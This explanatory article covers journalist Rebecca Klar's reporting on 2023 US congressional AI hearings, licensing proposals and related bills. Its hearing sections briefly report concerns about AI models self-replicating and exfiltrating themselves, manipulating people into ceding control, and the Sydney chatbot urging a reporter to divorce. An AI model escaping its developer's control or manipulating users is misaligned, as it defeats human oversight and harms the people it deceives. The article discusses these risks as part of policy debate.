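# Rebecca Klar's coverage of congressional AI hearings and the 2023 Senate AI push

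## Rebecca Klar's work at The Hill and the Congress she covered

Rebecca Klar is an American journalist who covered technology policy from October 2020 until the summer of 2024 for The Hill, a Washington news outlet that follows Congress and the White House. In those years Congress began to debate rules for generative AI, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Klar reported on the May 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman testified. Altman is the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. She also covered later proposals to license AI developers and the closed forums on AI that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held that autumn.

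Klar's reports are useful mainly because she wrote them at the time, before anyone knew which proposals would fail. The mood in Congress has changed since. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, described the race with China as the dominant concern in Congress and called the debate of two years earlier "far more fear-based". Opponents of broad regulation have some reason to remember 2023 that way. Readers can use daily news stories from that year to check this description against what senators and witnesses were saying.

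Klar studied English at Binghamton University and worked for local papers on Long Island and in York, Pennsylvania. She joined The Hill's breaking news desk in 2019. Ahmed (2020) reported her move to the technology team in October 2020 in *The Hill taps Klar to cover tech policy*. Roush (2024) reported in *Bloomberg Law hires Klar to cover EEOC*, on 29 July 2024, that she was leaving for Bloomberg Law to cover workplace issues and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. Her reporting on generative AI for The Hill therefore covers about eighteen months, from early 2023 to July 2024.

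Klar has probably written about AI since. In August 2025 she shared a story on the social network Bluesky that Bloomberg Law had published about hiring software, such as résumé screeners and personality tests, that may put autistic applicants at a disadvantage. Federal law doesn't require employers to disclose that they use such tools, so an applicant may not know when to ask for an accommodation under disability law. Klar likely wrote the story, but this is unconfirmed. The law firm Jackson Lewis, one of whose lawyers commented in the story, confirms that Bloomberg Law published it but does not name the writer.

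### News stories and a newsletter

AI was one of many subjects Klar covered. For her portfolio, she chose stories about falling revenue at Facebook's parent company, the push in Congress to ban TikTok, online abuse of women in politics, and traffickers who used messaging apps to find Ukrainian refugees. The Hill lists her August 2023 report on a judge's ruling that AI art cannot be copyrighted, and another, published nine days later, on a congressional subpoena to a group that monitors hate speech.

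Klar's beat had already covered most of the worries about chatbots that she went on to report. One of the portfolio pieces, "The AI arms race is on. Are regulators ready?", dates from when Microsoft and Google were rushing out their first generative tools. It opens with the risks of misinformation, biased results and personal data harvesting. People in Washington had been making the same complaints about social media for years.

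Klar also wrote The Hill's technology newsletter, sometimes with a colleague. A typical edition opened with a condensed story, directed readers to the website for the full version, and then ran short items, links to other outlets and a calendar of hearings. In July 2023 Klar and Kagubare led with two meetings held in two days. One was the Senate's first classified briefing on AI, given by senior intelligence and defence officials. The two reporters wrote that senators came out more worried than before but had not formed clear sides over legislation. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that AI had "extraordinary potential to make our lives better", then added after a pause, "If it doesn't kill us first." At the other meeting, Vice President Kamala Harris and civil rights and consumer groups discussed scams aimed at the elderly and discrimination in hiring.

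On 8 September 2023, Klar's *Senate to take on AI rules* set out the week ahead. Two Senate committees had scheduled AI hearings for the same hour on Tuesday, so a senator who sat on both had to choose between them. Schumer's first forum followed on Wednesday. Congress had no single place for making AI policy, and much of Klar's coverage that autumn reflected this.

### What a hearing does, and how a bill becomes law

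Committees hold hearings to gather evidence and air it in public. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks the subject and most of the witnesses, and the ranking member, who leads the minority, usually invites some too. Witnesses submit written statements, read a short version aloud, and then take questions from each member for a few minutes. Hearings don't change the law, but members use them to learn, to get a company to commit itself on the record, or to draw attention to a bill they have already drafted, often for more than one of these reasons at once.

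A member introduces a bill, and the chamber sends it to a committee, where most bills stop. If the chair wants to advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The Senate and the House of Representatives must then pass identical texts, and the president must sign the bill unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Bills that have not become law when the two-year Congress ends expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

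Klar covered bills that stalled at several of these points. In 2022, Klar, Mills Rodrigo and Kagubare reported in The Hill's newsletter, then called *Hillicon Valley*, that a House subcommittee had approved a national data privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The full committee also approved it, with votes from both parties, but it never got a vote on the House floor.

In the Senate, the majority leader decides which bills reach the floor and when. Two bills on children's online safety and privacy illustrate that power and its limits. The Senate Commerce Committee approved both in 2023, but Roll Call's *Congress tech plate is full with little time at the table* (2024) reported the following April that neither had come to a floor vote. Most Senate bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate (cloture), so a minority can block a bill that most senators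 support by withholding those votes (a filibuster). Klar pointed out on social media that when Schumer endorsed one of the two, the Kids Online Safety Act, 14 new co-sponsors brought its total to 62, enough to overcome a filibuster. In July 2024 the Senate voted 86 to 1 to end debate and passed both bills the following week, but the House let them lapse.

A Senate majority leader can block a bill more or less alone and can get a popular one through the Senate, but has no power over the House. In 2023 Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House, so any AI law needed both parties. Committees, rather than the leader, write most bills. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which questioned Altman. They could call witnesses, and that September they published an outline for an AI law,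 but they couldn't schedule a vote on it. Schumer could, but he had no comprehensive AI bill to bring to the floor.

### ChatGPT, social media and Section 230

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies had already used AI for years to recognise faces or steer vehicles, and Congress had paid only intermittent attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes these systems, which classify data or make decisions, from generative ones, which produce new text, images, video or computer code, often from a typed request. Anyone with a browser, including senators and their staff, could try ChatGPT, and other companies soon released rivals. Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* credits the release with making the debate over regulation more public and more urgent for governments.

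The senators who took up AI kept returning to their own record on social media. They had held hearings on it for years without passing a general privacy law or new protections for children. Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), a law firm memorandum from the day of the Altman hearing, lists the senators' concerns, including disinformation and consumer privacy, which were both familiar from the social media hearings.

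The law that came up most often in this context was Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. It protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook, because a court may not treat the platform as the publisher of another person's words. A separate clause protects platforms that take material down in good faith. The protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking cases.

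It also does not cover content that the company itself helps to create, which may include a chatbot's answers. A person defamed by an answer can argue that the developer produced the words, since the chatbot composed them. The developer can reply that the system only responded to a user with material that other people had written. In 2023, no court had settled the question.

Members of both parties thought Section 230 had served the public badly, but for different reasons. Democrats tended to complain that platforms left up too much harmful material, while Republicans tended to complain that they took down too much conservative speech. When senators said they must not repeat the mistake with AI, they did not necessarily agree on what the mistake was.

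One remedy, letting people sue, did appeal to some in both parties. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company that has harmed them. A law without one leaves enforcement to regulators and state attorneys general, who have limited staff and may have other priorities. Businesses usually oppose the idea because they expect many costly suits, some of them weak. The dispute had already caused trouble for the House privacy bill, which included such a right. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed one against AI companies in a bill on personal data and creative works. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office, argues that consumers need enforceable rules and that companies must be "liable legally".

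### A narrower bill: the COPIED Act

On 11 July 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced a narrower AI bill, the COPIED Act, which deals with where digital content comes from and who may train AI on it. Prowly's *Rebecca Klar*, an entry in a database of journalists, includes the opening of a report on the bill and attributes it to Klar. According to that opening, the bill would give companies that develop or share AI systems two years to let users attach provenance information to their work. This information is a software-readable label that records a file's origin and later changes. The bill would also give journalists, songwriters and other artists control over whether AI companies could train on their work.

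Kim (2024) reported in *Sens. Pitch COPIED Act To Fight AI-Content, Empower Artists* that the bill would also give creators a right to sue over unauthorised use. Music industry groups, including the Recording Academy and the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed it in a release from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, objected that the bill made "an end run around copyright law" and would restrict everyone who builds new expression on existing work, not just the large AI developers. The objection is serious because copyright law allows some uses without permission that a ban tied to a provenance label might prohibit.

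The law firm Mintz judged the bill unlikely to pass in that Congress in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes* (2024), and the bill lapsed. The sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*.

### AI hearings in the House

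The AI hearing reports that can be traced to Klar by name are about the Senate. She may well have covered House hearings too, and she followed other House business, including the bill to force a sale of TikTok. The Hill's newsletter reported on AI in the House while she was one of its regular writers, but the surviving copies of those items have no byline.

On 17 October 2023, The Hill's *Biden administration further curbs chip sales to China* listed two House hearings on AI for 10 a.m. the next day. The House had no Speaker that week because members had removed Kevin McCarthy on 3 October and had not agreed on a successor. Without a Speaker, the House could not pass bills, though its committees could still take testimony.

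Jon Leibowitz, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, and the actor Clark Gregg were among the witnesses at one of the two hearings, held by a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Hill reported that the witnesses pressed lawmakers to pass the stalled privacy bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reported in *US House subcommittee hearing dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations* that every witness backed federal privacy legislation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, took the main message to be that Congress had to pass a privacy law before it could regulate AI comprehensively.

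Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, went further in comments to The Hill. "We already have many of the regulatory tools that we need," Kak said, adding that starting from scratch would mostly serve the biggest firms. This view conflicted with calls in the Senate for a new agency. At the other hearing, before the Science Committee, Republican chairman Frank Lucas warned in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2023) that rushing to regulate could damage innovation and American leadership.

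### Reading news reports as evidence

Klar wrote news, and her stories show which statements and conflicts she and her editors selected. Her report on the COPIED Act, for instance, opened with artists' control over their work, while Mintz put deepfakes in its headline about the same bill and Public Knowledge led with copyright. Reporters lead with whatever seems new or likely to interest their readers, and editors usually write the headlines, so Klar's opening doesn't show that she supported the bill or thought deepfakes unimportant. Quoting Kennedy's joke about AI killing people likewise doesn't show whether she shared the fear or dismissed it.

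Authorship also needs checking, because blogs repost The Hill's emails and an edition of a newsletter that Klar usually wrote may be someone else's work. In October 2023, Klar and Shapero (2023) signed an edition about Schumer's next forum. Later that month, Lane (2023) introduced himself as a guest author "taking the reins" from them in an edition about President Biden's executive order on AI, and referred readers to a fuller story by another colleague, Brett Samuels.

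The Prowly database mixes newsletter editions with articles, cuts texts off mid-sentence and still lists The Hill as Klar's employer. Database copies are useful for finding a story, but the byline on The Hill's own page establishes who wrote it.

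## The May 2023 Senate hearing with Altman, Montgomery and Marcus

The Judiciary subcommittee began its hearing on 16 May 2023 with a recording that sounded like its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, warning of disinformation and "the unbridled exploitation of personal data". Blumenthal then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when he asked it how he would open the hearing. He thought the result impressive, but asked what would have happened if the recording had contained an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

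The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), covers almost three hours. Thirteen senators asked questions, including four from outside the subcommittee. Sam Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of systems like ChatGPT. All three wanted some regulation. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

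### The risks senators raised

Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. Altman expected AI to fully automate some jobs but thought the new jobs it created would be better. Marcus doubted that the past was a good guide to AI's effect on work. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would eventually replace a large share of human work, perhaps in 50 years.

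More senators asked about elections and disinformation than about jobs. Josh Hawley described a research paper in which language models used the news a group of people consumed to predict how that group would answer opinion surveys. He asked what a campaign or a foreign government might do with such predictions. Altman called manipulation by AI one of his greatest concerns and said people need to know when they are talking to a machine. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said her office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and it directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street.

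Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, asked the hardest questions about copyright. She wanted Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train models on artists' work without their consent. He said creators deserved control over their work and a share of the benefits, but he didn't make the promise. Klobuchar raised a similar worry about local newspapers, which she said needed to be paid for their reporting.

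Altman also agreed with Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that a national privacy law would be good, and said people should be able to keep their data out of training. Ossoff then asked how this would work for the vast amount of personal information that companies collect from the open web. Altman replied that he had meant only the questions and other material that users type into OpenAI's systems, which left out most of what Ossoff was asking about.

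Senators barely touched on national security. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said "we shouldn't allow that," then answered "Sure" when Graham asked again whether it could be done. Near the end, Blumenthal said the panel hadn't dealt with national security and would not do so that day. Other senators brought up children's safety, bias, AI's poor performance in languages other than English, and the power of a few large companies.

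### How much of the hearing concerned catastrophe

Early in the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's line that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post that collected the remarks on extreme risk, points out that he did not correct the misreading. But Marcus told the senators that he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman then said that his worst fear was "significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he didn't describe any.

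Altman was more specific when John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. The Associated Press, in a story Cheddar carried, interpreted this as a hint at systems that might manipulate people into giving up control. Altman also mentioned models that could help someone create new biological agents, a risk of human misuse that does not require the model to escape.

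Marcus was also alarmed, but mostly about persuasive lies on a huge scale, bad medical advice, market manipulation, and a handful of companies shaping what people believe. Unreliable systems that already existed could cause these harms. Blumenthal asked him when AI might become self-aware or improve itself. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness and that much greater self-improvement might take two years or twenty.

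Extreme risks came up in about half a dozen short exchanges. Toward the end Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that most of the time had gone to current risks and thought that appropriate, but he also wanted senators to make time for the dangers of more capable systems. The R Street Institute later called the debate of this period fear-based, and senators at this hearing were worried, but mainly about elections, jobs, fraud and privacy. Some critics thought fear of super-powerful AI distracted from present harms, among them the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian in The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), another copy of the Associated Press story.

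Hawley also asked about a March open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Marcus had signed it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and he cared more about holding back mass release until developers could show that a system was safe. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he objected to a fixed-length pause because nobody had said what would happen when it ended. Blumenthal worried that adversaries would keep developing AI, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said "nobody's pausing".

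### What each witness wanted

Altman asked for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests, including for dangerous capabilities, before release. Independent auditors would check the results so that senators would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone. He thought few companies could build the most advanced models, which would make those companies easier to oversee, and he wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects (whose models anyone can download and modify). By June 2026 he was urging Congress to reject pre-release approvals and pay for testing instead, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

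The hard part was deciding which models to license. Ossoff pressed Altman for a definition, since any law would need one. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, with a threshold that officials could change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities because it would be more accurate, though harder to write. Speaking off the cuff, he suggested covering any model that could persuade people or influence their beliefs. This seems at odds with his earlier statement to Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". Marcus had already cited research suggesting that existing chatbots could change their users' opinions, so under a broad reading of Altman's test, GPT-4 might have needed a licence.

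Montgomery argued for precision regulation, in which Congress would define high-risk uses of AI and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects, including bias. Her best argument was that waiting for a new agency could delay action on harms that were already happening. Existing regulators had authority over areas such as lending and hiring, and a company that discriminated was responsible whether a person or a program had made the decision.

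Two Democrats found weaknesses in this approach. Chris Coons of Delaware said existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono pointed out that the same chatbot can write a joke or a message meant to deceive voters. A rule about uses is easier to apply to a program that screens job applicants than to a chatbot with many uses.

Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Developers would have to make a case that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. An agency would monitor systems after release and could recall them. He also wanted public funding for research into making AI trustworthy. He argued that even the people who build these systems don't fully understand them, and that a company's good intentions may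 not last. He said OpenAI had begun with a promise to work free of any need for financial return, but seven years later was "largely beholden to Microsoft".

He also proposed an international body for AI safety, comparing it to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund. He said companies might welcome common rules because training a separate model for every country would be very expensive. Altman supported the idea of global standards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could lead because of its influence over AI companies and the supply of advanced chips.

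### Where the witnesses parted

Graham's questions made the witnesses' split over licensing obvious. He said nobody can just build a nuclear power plant, because a commission has to license it. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, and whether an agency should oversee them. Altman said yes to both, and Marcus said "Absolutely" to the agency. Montgomery said she had "some nuances" and didn't think a new agency was needed. Asked whether AI tools should need licences, she said only "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham told her he couldn't understand how anyone could oppose an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever.

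Her opposition softened under friendlier questioning. Booker, whose parents had both worked for IBM, asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI, much as several federal agencies regulate cars. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether Congress should work on creating one, she said that it should have the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and understand new risks, and then agreed. She may not have changed her mind about a new agency, but she had not ruled one out as firmly as her exchange with Graham suggests.

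Kennedy asked all three witnesses for two or three specific reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Montgomery started with transparency and governance, but Kennedy interrupted to ask "Governance by whom?" and "Which rules?" Montgomery eventually said Congress should define the highest-risk uses, and pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act, which would ban some of them. Marcus and Altman each gave a numbered list, and both lists included an official check before release. Altman replied "I love my current job" when Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules.

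Altman and Marcus disagreed about which systems to check. Altman's proposed licence depended on what a model could do and was meant mainly for future systems. Marcus focused on how many people would use a product, and suggested that a company might release one to a million or ten million people and look for problems, but should get outside review before reaching 100 million. His approach would have applied to chatbots already on the market. He told Booker that he would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that had advised a New York Times reporter to get a divorce.

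Both of the subcommittee's leaders had doubts about creating an agency. Blumenthal said Congress could create ten, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". Hawley said agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and proposed a private right of action instead: "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman thought people already could, but said clearer laws would be good. Marcus didn't want to rule lawsuits out but warned that a case can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. Montgomery favoured holding companies to a standard of reasonable care, which Blumenthal thought was compatible with Hawley's idea.

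*Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, put election integrity and company liability in its headline. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley was still arguing that developers should be liable at a September 2026 hearing, which Altman declined to attend.

### The Hill's account and the transcript

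The Hill summarised the hearing for its newsletter readers in fewer than 400 words. The summary has no byline and directs readers to a full report on the website, so what it leaves out is not evidence that Klar missed something.

The item emphasised "a degree of bipartisan unity" and said that Republicans and Democrats asked largely similar questions. The transcript supports this. Blackburn and Klobuchar both worried about payment for creative work, and Graham and the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch both compared AI to nuclear reactors. Senators disagreed about remedies, but not along party lines. Graham and Hawley, both Republicans, had quite different views of a new agency.

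The Hill also said that senators focused on risks from AI in general, "especially to jobs", rather than on OpenAI's conduct. The general point is fair, with Blackburn's questions about music as the main exception. The emphasis on jobs is harder to support because election manipulation and disinformation took up more of the questioning, although jobs were Blumenthal's main worry and Hawley put them first on a closing list of harms.

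The newsletter's omissions matter more. It does not mention Montgomery, Marcus or licensing, so a reader would not learn that the witnesses disagreed. It reports that senators "weighed" a new agency and a right to sue, but not that the head of OpenAI had asked for the agency. That request was probably the day's most newsworthy event, and Altman's general promise to work with the government is a weak substitute. The newsletter also omits Kennedy's question about AI killing everyone and Altman's answer about models that copy themselves.

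The item does, however, include comments that Blumenthal made to The Hill or other reporters, presumably outside the hearing, since they do not appear in the official transcript. He said there were "a lot of legs for a bill" and that a proposal could come that session, citing Chuck Schumer's early work on a framework. The newsletter reported his optimism but concluded that no clear path to regulation had emerged. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) similarly reported broad agreement that AI needed regulation but no firm conclusions about how.

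Other outlets emphasized different parts of the hearing. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), an early version of the Associated Press story, came out before Montgomery and Marcus had spoken but quoted Montgomery's prepared case for precision regulation. Axios (2023) listed licensing among six themes and said the hearing had made the differences between OpenAI and IBM "crystal clear". It also said a new agency might have the same trouble with staff and funding as existing ones. Axios did not mention Blackburn's copyright questions, while The Hill at least mentioned intellectual property.

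Axios also focused more on how warmly senators treated Altman. It noted that technology executives usually face hostile questions from both parties, but senators welcomed him as an entrepreneur who kept the country competitive. VentureBeat contrasted the hearing with the grillings that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had received. In the transcript, Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn", and Blumenthal said he cared "deeply and intensely" about the dangers. Graham directed his impatience at Montgomery, who had resisted the agency that Altman supported.

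Altman had spoken with lawmakers before he testified. Both Blumenthal and Booker referred to earlier private conversations with him, and Axios reported that about 60 lawmakers had dinner with him the night before and questioned him for more than two hours. Afterwards Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who co-chaired the congressional AI Caucus, called him "so forthcoming" and said there was nothing menacing about him.

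## The dispute over licensing AI developers

On 8 September 2023, less than four months after the Altman hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law that included a licensing system. Klar mentioned the outline twice in that day's newsletter but did not explain its contents. The outline was under 600 words, and the senators expected to revise it. Blumenthal said they had "no pride of authorship" and invited criticism. He hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington.

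### What the senators proposed

The outline that Senator Blumenthal's office published has five parts, which cover licensing, legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The national security part would restrict exports of advanced models and hardware to countries such as China and Russia. The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy and safety, and would give people a right to know when they are dealing with AI. The consumer part includes a right to human review of important automated decisions and strict limits on generative AI for children.

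An independent oversight body would run the licensing system. Companies would have to register with it if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A licence would require a company to supply information about its models, manage risks, test models before deployment, control how it handles data, and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, since an official who hopes for a job at an AI company may be lenient with it.

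The senators' outline is much vaguer about violations. The oversight body could take enforcement action, state attorneys general might share that power, and injured people could sue. But the outline sets no fines and no procedure for revoking a licence, although Altman had wanted the agency to have that power. It also does not specify whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. The word "register" is ambiguous too, since it could mean filing a form or applying for a licence that officials can refuse.

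On liability, the senators wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. AI companies could then no longer use that law as a defence, but anyone suing them would still need a legal claim, such as defamation. The outline therefore adds a private right of action for breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms that courts recognise. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought this could lead to many lawsuits but would also let people assert their rights. The two senators had a separate bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity, as Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript*.

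### The hearing of 12 September

Four days later the Judiciary subcommittee questioned three witnesses about the outline. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was the outline's strongest supporter. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not enough to deal with every problem, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said, and a company likewise should not be able to release the most advanced models without one.

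In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith went further than the senators and also asked for licences for the data centres that run highly capable models. Their operators would have to meet security standards, know who their customers were, and be able to stop an AI system that controlled something like a power grid. Smith called this last ability a "safety brake" and praised the senators for recognising the need for one. But their outline used the phrase for measures such as telling people about automated decisions, so Smith and the senators agreed on less than the shared term suggests.

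William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing. He was less worried about frontier models, the most advanced ones. He said artificial general intelligence that escapes human control was "science fiction, not reality", because people decide what to connect a model to and can keep a human in charge of critical decisions. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true".

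Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, wanted Congress to go beyond audits, assessments and certifications, which he called necessary "half measures" that companies tend to turn into box-checking. He wanted rules on how companies design AI, legal duties of loyalty and care, and outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places. He praised the senators for combining several tools, but his argument exposes a weakness in licensing, since an official who checks whether a company has properly tested its emotion-recognition system has already accepted that companies may sell such systems.

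John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doubted that senators knew enough to legislate on this scale. He said they were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and expected "baby steps". He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had a much simpler bill that would require telling consumers when an AI system had produced something and who owned the system.

Klar's newsletter for The Hill that day, *Does anyone compete with Google in online search?* (2023), led with the Google antitrust trial. Its item on the hearing covered Hawley pressing Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot above 13, and did not mention licensing. The longer report on The Hill's website, *Hawley presses Microsoft president over minimum age for AI-powered tool*, does not mention licensing either. That report has no byline in the archived copy, so it may not be Klar's.

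Yet licensing came up in the same exchange. Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children. Smith said he was not asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that none existed. The age limit was a reasonable story for a general audience, but the report left out that Microsoft's president was asking for a federal licence.

### Whether to regulate models or their uses

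Dally wanted the government to focus on how AI is used. A model that helps choose a medical procedure can seriously harm a patient, he said, while one that controls a building's temperature will at worst waste some power or leave people uncomfortable. IBM had made a similar argument in May. Dally also objected to licensing the creation of models on practical grounds, since most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive and developers can train them anywhere in the world. If American rules were too strict, he argued, the best people would go elsewhere.

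Smith agreed with Dally about ordinary applications. A bank may not discriminate against mortgage applicants, with or without AI, so regulators mainly need to enforce existing laws. He thought frontier models were different because they can do so many things and developers may not discover the limits of their abilities until people use them. He asked senators to imagine a university researcher whose model did only four things well but could help someone create a virus that spread around the world. Someone trying to create such a virus would presumably ignore a rule about uses.

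Dally's point about USB drives therefore supports both sides, because a licence to train models would be easy to evade, but the best chance to stop a dangerous model comes before its release. When Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat, asked what a company would need permission to do, Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He said developers might also have to tell an oversight body when a big training run began and ended. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it.

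The comparison is less reassuring than Smith intended, because the aviation agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed and left much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees. Blumenthal also brought up the 737 MAX, but as evidence that other countries look to American regulators when a plane needs fixing. Certification has probably made flying much safer over the decades, but regulators who depend on a company's expertise can overlook the same problems the company does.

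### A new body or existing agencies

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that existing agencies had the competence and experience to regulate AI, according to Mintz (2023). The FTC was already investigating OpenAI, which was one reason Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Khan about the FTC's stance on AI. Klar's newsletter covered the letter on the day of the hearing.

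IBM and Google also opposed a new AI regulator, Kang (2023) reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wrote in a letter after the May hearing that the country did not need one, according to ITIF's *Spooked by ChatGPT, US Lawmakers Want to Create an AI Regulator* (2023).

Blumenthal answered this objection in his opening statement. He said the country has laws on airline and drug safety, but no one thinks this removes the need for specific rules for cars or medical devices. Smith thought Congress needed both a new agency and more capable existing ones. He didn't want to move drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration to an AI agency, so the FDA would have to learn to assess AI.

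Khan's view is most convincing where AI is a new way to break an old law, as with fraud or discrimination in lending. It is weaker for frontier models. Some people think releasing one may itself be dangerous and want developers to get permission first, but the FTC usually acts after a company has done something unfair or deceptive and can't require that permission. Congress could give that power to an existing department, so requiring checks before release would not necessarily take a new agency.

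### Large companies and open-source developers

Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. Dally wanted AI tools to be widely available, "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms", and thought academics and entrepreneurs should be able to release models without huge barriers. Smith acknowledged the danger, telling Ossoff that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one. He repeated the point to GeekWire after the hearing.

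Smith's proposals still gave some reason for suspicion. He wanted developers to run highly capable models only in licensed data centres, which Microsoft was one of the few companies able to build and rent out. Dally's position also suited his employer, since Nvidia sells more chips if more people build models. Neither man was necessarily wrong, but senators had good reason to want witnesses with less at stake.

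Supporters of licensing replied that it need only cover the most advanced models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed licences for advanced general-purpose models in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. OpenAI's founders had suggested exempting smaller companies and open-source projects whose models fell below a "significant capability threshold", which Quartz (2023) found vague. This addresses the concern about start-ups fairly well, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to apply for a licence.

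Licensing doesn't solve the problem of powerful open-source models. If officials revoke the licence for a model that anyone could download, they can't get the copies back. Smith hoped that safety systems in data centres would let people run open models while blocking the worst uses. That works only if people run the models in those data centres, and Dally had just explained how easily they could take a model elsewhere. A licensing body would have to be very cautious about open release or accept that it could not correct its mistakes.

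### How to define the threshold

Ossoff kept returning to the wording of a law, asking whether it should cover whichever models were the most powerful at a given time or every model above a fixed level. Smith called this one of the critical questions and said people in industry, government and universities were still working on it. Dally said the answer depended on the application. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought Congress would have to define its terms before anyone could license AI developers properly.

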